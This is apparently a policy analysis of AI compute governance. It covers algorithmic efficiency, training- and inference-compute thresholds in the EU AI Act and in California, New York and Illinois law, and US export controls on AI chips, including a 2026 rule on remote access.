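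A small developer gets much of its advantage from better data and the outputs of larger models, and less from new algorithms. This may explain how catch-up can be fast while small-scale algorithmic progress is slow. A government that wanted to slow the spread of a capability would then have reason to care about who can query the leading models in bulk, as well as who has chips.

### The access effect and the performance effect

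Pilz and colleagues look at efficiency from the point of view of someone with money to spend. Hardware prices determine how much compute an investment i buys, which they write as f_h(i). Algorithms then determine how much performance p comes out of that compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so the same result costs less to achieve. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

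The improvement lets more people afford a given level of performance (the access effect). It also lets the same budget buy more performance, even for those with the largest budgets (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues imagine a large AI company, a medium-sized firm and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large company reaches a dangerous capability first. The firm reaches it later and the individual later still, but by then the large company has more advanced capabilities that the other two lack.

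Efficiency gains that everyone shares don't by themselves widen the capability gap between leaders and others. On the 2025 capability scale, having 100 times as much compute adds about 0.77, and improving everyone's methods equally doesn't change that difference. The gap widens when leaders also spend more, as they have done. Pilz and colleagues cite training costs of $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. The gap widens further if leaders keep their best methods secret, or if new methods work best at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

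Leads can also shrink as performance nears its maximum. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds almost nothing and others catch up. But in direct contests such as financial trading, a slightly better model may win most of the rewards. A state that expects military AI to resemble trading has a strong reason to buy more compute even when the extra performance is small.

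This supports the case for governing frontier AI by watching the few companies with the most compute. Pilz and colleagues want those companies to test for new dangerous capabilities and warn the government when they find them.

The spread of capabilities is harder to control, because restricting compute only delays it. An actor stuck at a hundredth of the leader's compute would match the leader's present capability in about four years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, two and a half years at 6x, and under two at 16x. Defenders could use that time to prepare, for instance by screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, but preparation helps less where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biology. Pilz and colleagues think governments might have to prevent the spread of some capabilities entirely, and admit that controls on compute might not be enough.

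These delays disappear when developers publish a model's parameters for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that such open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. At the pace of progress in the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, models improve by about 0.18 on the paper's scale in four months, roughly the gain from tripling training compute. Open-weight developers with less than a third of the leaders' compute are presumably making up the difference with distillation, good methods or training aimed at the benchmarks.

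The time to prepare for a capability that ends up in published weights may therefore be months, no matter how slowly the cost of training falls. Some dangerous abilities could take longer to appear in open models than the lag in average benchmark scores suggests. But a regulator who relied on the four-year figure would have much less time than expected.

### Whether compute caps would slow better algorithms

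Algorithmic progress erodes limits on compute, so it matters whether those limits could also slow algorithmic research. They might, since researchers need compute to test ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the first attempt to measure how much they need.

Barnett, also at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had published unusually full details. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. The original transformer paper, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could now do that much computation in less than a day.

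A quarter of the innovations needed negligible total computation. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so checking the results didn't require training a whole model, though testing some of them required many chips at once.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under two caps. One limited the total FLOP for an innovation's experiments to the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The other limited researchers to hardware equivalent to eight H100s. Each cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations on the list. Both caps are far stricter than anything now in law, and Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He draws the same conclusion about export controls on chips, since rival states already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

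The study could underestimate or overestimate how much compute caps would restrict research. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and confirming that an idea works at full scale can take far more compute than trying it out. Epoch AI quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Both points suggest that caps would restrict research more than the count implies. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would adapt by running smaller experiments and looking for ideas that need little compute. The study also leaves out post-training and everything that closed companies keep secret.

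Among research innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the FLOP used rose about 2.5x a year, much faster than the price of computation fell. If that growth continues, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP, and a cap around that level might slow research noticeably. Such a cap would still be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute used to train frontier models in 2025.

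Barnett's results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. The transformer took little compute to invent, but it became far more valuable on large clusters. A cap on large runs probably wouldn't have prevented the invention, but it could have delayed most of the benefit.

### Compute spent after training

Even within one company, a model trained with less compute can be much more capable. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which it released about six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the 2025 capability scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap about as large as a typical year of frontier progress. On that estimate, a regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

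One reason is that GPT-5 earned its score by reasoning at length before answering, which takes inference compute. Reasoning also raises scores within a single model. On the index that Scher used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 with reasoning switched on and 41 with it off. Scher also compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and beats it when reasoning is switched on. But it costs more to use, which offsets part of the saving in training, because its price per token is similar and it produces many more tokens.

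How much inference cost matters depends on what people want to do with the model. Scher argues that it hardly matters for catastrophic misuse, and mentions a study in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. At that price, an attacker cares whether the model can do the job at all. The commenter replied that inference cost does matter for ordinary commercial work, which is closer to the limit of what models can do. Both seem right, so inference cost protects society least against catastrophic misuse, which is regulators' main worry.

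In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) objects that existing compute thresholds apply to training but not to inference. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer compensates with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. The hundredfold reduction is illustrative, not measured, but its direction fits the examples above.

This problem mainly affects rules about training. Inference still runs on chips, and a company with more of them can run more copies of a model or let each copy think for longer. A count of its hardware, such as in H100-equivalents, reflects that ability. As more capability comes from inference, an actor's total compute becomes a better indication of what it can do, and a more tempting measure of its importance.

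Ansari listed twenty mechanisms regulators could use at this stage and rated how ready each one is, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Six monitor what a system is doing, for instance by counting the tokens it uses for reasoning. Seven help verify claims about the system, for example with a hardware-backed certificate that a particular model produced an answer. The other seven enforce limits, for instance by capping how fast a customer can send requests or shutting down a deployment.

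Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have commercial technology behind them. That is encouraging, but a high rating means only that companies sell the underlying technology. For example, providers can record which region handled a request, but the record doesn't prove where the chips were. Cryptographic proof that a given model produced a given output still needs years of research. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating, so the ratings are reasonably consistent, though the sample is small.

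The mechanisms also work best when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari finds none adequate against a capable state running its own systems. Retraining a model can remove its built-in safeguards, though outside controls such as account checks may survive. The ratings don't cover models that people run on their own hardware, where no provider can keep records or refuse a request. The privacy objection is also stronger for running models than for training them, because a regulator who inspects individual requests sees what people ask.

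## Training-compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have attached legal duties to training compute, although it predicts capability imperfectly. A developer planning a large training run estimates how many operations it will take. If the total is above the legal threshold, the developer may have to notify a regulator, test the model, report accidents or protect the model from theft.

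Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but they regulate the compute used to train it, mostly because they can apply a compute threshold earlier. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips. According to a passage of the EU's AI Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. By then someone may have misused or copied it. Some duties, such as keeping the model secure, also need to apply during training, when nobody can yet test the finished model.

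A compute threshold is also convenient for the many companies that fall well below it. Without one, they might have to test their models to find out whether the law's testing requirements apply to them.

### The European Union

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Companies that provide these models have documentation and copyright duties, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", the company must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model adequately secure. A model falls into this second tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is this capable once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

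The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company must report its training compute. They aren't binding, but the Commission enforces this part of the AI Act and says it will follow them. A company should estimate a model's total training compute before starting the main pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and the method behind it. If the estimate is lower, the company must keep tracking the total, because later refinement of the model counts towards it.

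The company can contest the presumption by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced, using evidence such as benchmark results or forecasts from smaller runs. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, so a company usually has to document that its model is behind the leaders to escape the second tier. The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets the Commission place a model below 10^25 in the second tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

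A lower threshold helps decide which models count as general-purpose. The Commission's test is whether a model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference models, trained by academic groups and non-profits purely for research, were unrepresentative. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold but does not count as general-purpose, because it can only play chess.

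These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### What counts towards the total

The Commission accepts two methods of estimating compute. One is the formula from parameters and tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it gives

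C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but well below the 10^26 that American states use. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but no state law would cover the model, however large the company. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a real example. Austria's regulator puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

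The European Commission allows an error of 30 percent either way, which makes no difference here because even the low end of that range, 2.5 × 10^25, is above the threshold. What a company has to count can matter much more. The Act's total includes compute used to generate artificial training data, so a company that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and, in distillation, the compute that trained the larger "parent" model.

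The exclusion for parent models is large. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above generates a trillion tokens of private text, and a small model with 8 billion parameters trains on them. Generating the text takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the small model adds about 5 × 10^22. The total is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, even though the small model owes much of its ability to the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train its parent.

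This rule is defensible because a company distilling someone else's model often can't find out how much compute was used to train it. If the parent model is on the EU market, its developer has duties too. But a company might keep the parent for internal use and sell only the small distilled model. The guidelines' broad notion of a model's "lifecycle" could cover some of these arrangements, and the Commission could place the small model in the higher tier, but neither is certain.

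A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the model above, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier could add more compute than the EU's whole threshold without exceeding that limit. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, so a modifier that knows less can face a stricter limit.

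### The United States

The 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies training models above either threshold had to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. States have kept the 10^26 threshold.

*California Senate Bill 53*, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". The law requires these developers to publish basic facts about each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

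Heavier duties apply if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These "large frontier developers" must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

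SB 53 makes less use of compute's main advantage than the EU's rules do. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but it doesn't have to tell anyone then. It publishes its report when it releases the model. The EU's rules give officials earlier notice, and the revoked federal order would have too.

New York passed the RAISE Act, then rewrote it to resemble California's law more closely. Governor Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners, renew it at least every two years and share the cost of the office that supervises them. That office will publish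 a list of the companies that have filed.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is stricter than the other two laws because it requires annual audits by an independent third party, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. An earlier, engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars auditors from having a financial stake in the developer and forbids developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could presumably pass.

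| Law | Compute line | Company test | Distinctive duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, open to rebuttal | None | Notice before training; evaluation and risk reduction | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue for heavier duties | Published safety framework; incident reports in 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Same | Incident reports in 72 hours; ownership statement | January 2027 |
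| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Same | Annual independent audit | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because leading developers operate in all of them. That seems right about the content of the rules, but the penalties are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation and New York's rises to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

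### What a run of 10^26 operations takes

The Commission's other method of estimating compute works from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the average share of that speed it achieves. The same formula gives the size of cluster that would reach the American line in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation,

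N = 10^26 / (7.776 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 32,500

The run needs roughly 32,000 H100s and would cost about $390 million at $5.60 per chip-hour, the 2024 rental price that Sastry and colleagues assumed.

The number of chips needed halves, to about 16,000, if the developer trains entirely on 8-bit numbers, because the H100 is twice as fast at them. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers, and the states count operations on whole numbers and decimals alike. Switching to shorter numbers therefore makes the same legal threshold cheaper to reach, and could bring developers under the law even if their spending and hardware haven't grown.

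### How many models are above the lines

Published counts of models above the compute thresholds are rough because companies rarely disclose the training compute of closed models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at only a handful in 2026. It also cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but doesn't name the analysts who made them.

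The EU's threshold is a tenth as high and covers more models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Lawmakers had meant the threshold to identify the most advanced models. If it covers dozens, many of them will be some way behind the leaders, and the Commission may have to review many arguments that they should not be included.

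### A measure of risk or a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, argued against these laws in detail in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. She also thinks governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Small models keep overtaking large ones. In one of her examples, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter model released a year earlier, in 2023. Techniques applied after training also add abilities that aren't reflected in the amount of compute used for training.

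The example is less damaging to compute thresholds than it looks. Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama on about 15 trillion, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon therefore used about five times as much training compute, though it has more than twenty times as many parameters. A fivefold saving in a year is within the range of efficiency estimates for the period, but it still supports her point that a fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly.

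Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using compute to identify models that deserve notification and further testing. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that regulators shouldn't use it alone to choose safeguards. The test results would inform that choice. They prefer compute to the available alternatives as a first filter because it rises with capability, developers can calculate it early and outsiders can check it. Pistillo and colleagues also treat the threshold as a first filter.

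Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a threshold is for. It is as poor a measure of risk as Hooker says, but if it is used as a filter, catching some harmless models is acceptable because later tests will clear them. Missing a dangerous model is worse because nobody may ever test it. Hooker's objection is strongest for small specialised models and distilled ones, which can be dangerous far below the threshold. The revoked American order included a separate biological threshold to try to address the small specialised models, but none of the four laws has a similar one.

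By this standard the EU's law is better designed than the state laws. The Commission can apply it to a dangerous model below the compute threshold and exempt a harmless one above it. The state laws rely on the threshold alone, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside all three even if tests show that it can help build a biological weapon. California's legislature acknowledged in its law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

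Heim and Koessler have the better argument where the law offers such a second route to coverage. But even the EU's version is a little harsher than a filter, since crossing the compute threshold brings the full set of duties unless the company successfully contests it. California's law comes closer to their two steps for large developers. Compute determines whom the law covers, and tests against capability thresholds then guide the safeguards. Its weakness is that each company sets its own capability thresholds.

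### Testing capabilities directly

A law could apply to any model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities, instead of using a compute threshold. This would cover small, efficient models that have these abilities and exclude large models that don't. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission add benchmarks to the Act's criteria.

Capability tests can't be run before a model is trained, so a law that relied on them would lose its early warning. The European Commission also notes that outside evaluators are a young profession and may use inconsistent methods. And a company that takes on legal duties when its model scores well has a reason to test it less thoroughly, either by using weak prompts or by stopping before it finds the best ones. A regulator could reduce this problem by running the tests itself, but it would need access to every model that might qualify. Capability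 tests look more useful after a compute threshold has narrowed the list of models to test.

### Regulating the company

Legislators have also tried basing thresholds on the developer's size. New York's original law defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The law also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The amending bill's new definitions also omit the distillation rule, which was the only provision in these laws aimed directly at small models that gain their abilities from large ones.

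California moved in the same direction while drafting SB 53. It raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The stated reason was to address opposition to the bill.

A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies the heavier paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with enough investment could pay for a $390 million training run before it had any sales. It would have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit. A threshold based on spending would make it meet those requirements too.

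Regulating companies also makes more sense as capability comes from sources other than one big training run. A company may now improve its systems through distillation, refinement and long reasoning across many models, and its security and internal oversight affect all of them. The state laws get little of this benefit because they apply only to companies that have trained a 10^26-operation model, and the framework they require covers only a company's frontier models. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would tier duties by developer size, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

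A company's spending on compute roughly measures its overall influence in AI. A government that collected this figure to assign duties would also have a ranking of companies, which it might be tempted to use for other purposes.

### Lines that move

Hooker recommends dynamic thresholds and prefers an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. Legislators have tried several ways to keep thresholds current. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, with a state agency setting the compute figure from 2027, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained. The cost test would have exempted larger training runs as the price of computation fell. If that price halves every two years, a $390 million run costs less than $100 million after about four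 years, and a developer could then exceed 10^26 operations and still be exempt.

SB 53 is more cautious about changing its definitions. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, but any change needs a new law. The department has to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law covers them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders could verify the result. These criteria favour compute over capability tests.

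In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself, subject to the usual checks on delegated legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to an update.

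It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Suppose the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was right three years ago. If the largest training runs doubled every six months, they are now 64 times larger, and the threshold would have to rise to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP to keep pace. But if methods became three times as efficient each year, it would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to keep covering the same capability, which is about 1,700 times lower than the first figure.

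The higher threshold suits a law about new dangers, which will probably appear first in the largest models. The EU's definition of systemic risk and California's instructions for its annual review both fit this purpose, since they refer to the most advanced models. But with the higher threshold, the law would stop covering a dangerous capability just as more people could afford it. The lower threshold would keep covering it, but it would also cover some small developers that couldn't afford to comply.

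A threshold tied to the largest existing training run would also make each company's duties depend on how much compute its rivals use. If the law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the leader's compute, the leader could free some of its competitors from regulation by using more compute for its next model.

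## Controlling who can obtain and rent advanced chips

Training-compute thresholds impose duties on developers but leave them free to train models. Export controls act earlier and more bluntly, by keeping chips from some buyers. The United States has used them since October 2022, mainly against China. In November 2026 it extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### How a chip control works

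American export controls usually work by requiring a licence. Before shipping a controlled chip, the seller applies for one from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Depending on the rules, officials start from a presumption of approval, start from a presumption of denial, or judge case by case. A government can therefore loosen or tighten a control a great deal without changing which chips it covers.

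BIS also has to define which chips it controls. Its 2022 rule considered both a chip's processing performance and its interconnect bandwidth, meaning how fast it exchanges data with other chips. A manufacturer could comply with such a rule by slowing the interconnect without slowing the processor. In October 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth test and added a limit on performance density, which is processing performance relative to the chip's area. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into an equally powerful system. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, think the Chinese company DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the October 2023 change.

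The controls also list destinations, with the strictest treatment for Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Companies could easily get around such a list by opening a subsidiary elsewhere, so since 2023 the controls have also covered any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this applies wherever the subsidiary operates, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

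Nvidia's most advanced chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The US government claims authority over these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. A sale from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need an American licence.

Enforcement depends heavily on the companies in the supply chain. BIS can't follow each chip after its sale, so it requires sellers to find out who their customers are and how they plan to use the chips. A seller breaks the law if it ships chips when it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer is secretly buying for someone else.

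### From the largest possible lead to a sales ratio

Before 2022, the United States generally aimed to stay one or two generations ahead of China in important technologies. The Biden administration abandoned that approach, and its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the aim was now as large a lead as possible in some technologies, including advanced chips. In 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement to dozens more countries, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It presumed approval for most of their applications, so the rule served more to monitor these countries' purchases than to block them.

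BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, went much further. Published in the last days of the Biden administration, it would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies would have had easy access, arms-embargoed countries would have had almost none, and countries in between would have faced caps on the compute they could import. The rule would also have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models, so that restricted countries couldn't import trained models instead of chips.

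Companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, raised the concern that middle-tier countries might build a modest AI industry of their own, outside American control, instead of competing for promotion or turning to China. It also suggested that controls on model weights might push these countries towards open-source models.

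The new administration then started allowing some sales to China. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. In January 2026, a BIS rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200.

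Shipments to China also may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users, according to Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The seller must certify that the exports won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would have served them. It must also check who uses the chips and prevent unauthorised remote access. Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy to China* lists further promises about military use and the transfer of model weights, and calls the policy unenforceable. That seems right for the promises on use, since an American company has few ways to see what runs inside a Chinese data centre. The volume limit is easier to enforce because it depends on the seller's own shipments.

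The volume limit is also generous. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American lead over China in total compute at roughly 10 to 1, with a plausible range of 9 to 12. Suppose the United States has the equivalent of 10 million H100s and China has 1 million. If American buyers take 2 million H200s and Chinese buyers take 1 million, the totals become 12 million and 2 million, and the lead falls to 6 to 1. The fall would be smaller in practice, because American companies also buy newer chips that the rule bars China from buying. But selling China up to half as many chips as American buyers take moves the overall ratio towards 2 to 1, however large the lead was at the start.

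Phillips-Robins and Tan would instead fix America's compute lead over China at perhaps 8 or 9 to 1, and sell China only chips that match those its own manufacturers can produce in large numbers. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter version that would allow exports only while American data-centre compute was at least ten times China's.

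To run either scheme, officials need to know how much compute China has, and estimates differ widely. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Huawei's best chip, the 910C, has roughly three-quarters of the processing power of an H100 or H200, so if all the Ascends were 910Cs, the two estimates would be equivalent to about 150,000 and 600,000 H100s. Chips last for years, so an error in one year's estimate would carry over into later totals, even if later production estimates were accurate.

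A ratio rule would also give China a reason to understate how many domestic chips it has, because a lower count would let it import more American ones. American chipmakers would have little reason to correct the count, since they want to sell more chips.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company can train a model on chips it rents. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Data centres there rented computing time to Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the same hardware, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts.

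This was apparently legal. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside export controls because the customer receives no goods, software or technology, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Diffusion Rule would have restricted some cloud access, but it never took effect. A bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. A revised bill, the Remote Access Security Act, later passed the House too. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported resistance from industry groups and foreign governments, which were wary of such a broad new power over an international service.

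In the end the executive branch acted without a new law.

### The remote-access rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) became public on 16 November and took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies during the government's 60-day comment period.

A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies, or others from Macau and the D:5 countries, access to a significant amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million aggregate TPP. For an H100 working on 8-bit numbers, speed times bit length gives

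TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and the limit is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The H100 runs at half the speed with 16-bit numbers, but the bit length doubles, so the answer is the same. A newer chip with twice the TPP would halve the number to about 380. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it has more and faster memory, which makes it better at running models. The limit doesn't account for this difference.

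A cluster of 760 H100s is small for frontier training. At 40 percent of nominal speed, it would take a little over six months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than five years to perform 10^26. The limit should therefore cover every large training run, at least until better methods let much smaller clusters do the same work. It also covers companies that rent many chips just to serve a finished model to their users.

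The limit applies to each data centre, or to several linked to work as a single pool, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be of little use for training one large model but would work reasonably well for inference.

The requirement continues after the sale. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later starts renting a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide each application case by case, and hasn't said what it will consider.

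#### Checks on ownership

The rule covers compute supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, which BIS takes to include renting to a non-Chinese customer that is training a model on a Chinese company's behalf. The chip seller must get information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the seller knows about the prohibited use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

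This presumption may be the most important part of the rule. An unanswered question counts against the seller, so Nvidia and the server makers have a reason to demand customer lists from data centres that BIS could never inspect itself. In many other areas of law, a company is safer if it doesn't ask awkward questions.

There is an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users of a shop or social network. The exception covers compute used only for this purpose, and claiming it requires filing a report. BIS argues that recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

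#### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the sellers report the shipments. BIS will judge applications case by case, partly on how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

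The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

#### Factories and the end of the Diffusion Rule

A Chinese company might also design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it. Under earlier rules, factories and packaging companies had to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled data-centre chip, but they had several ways to rebut that presumption. The new rule removes some of those ways for designers from certain countries. It also affects some countries that aren't its main target. Holland & Knight points out that chip designers based in Israel can no longer count as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

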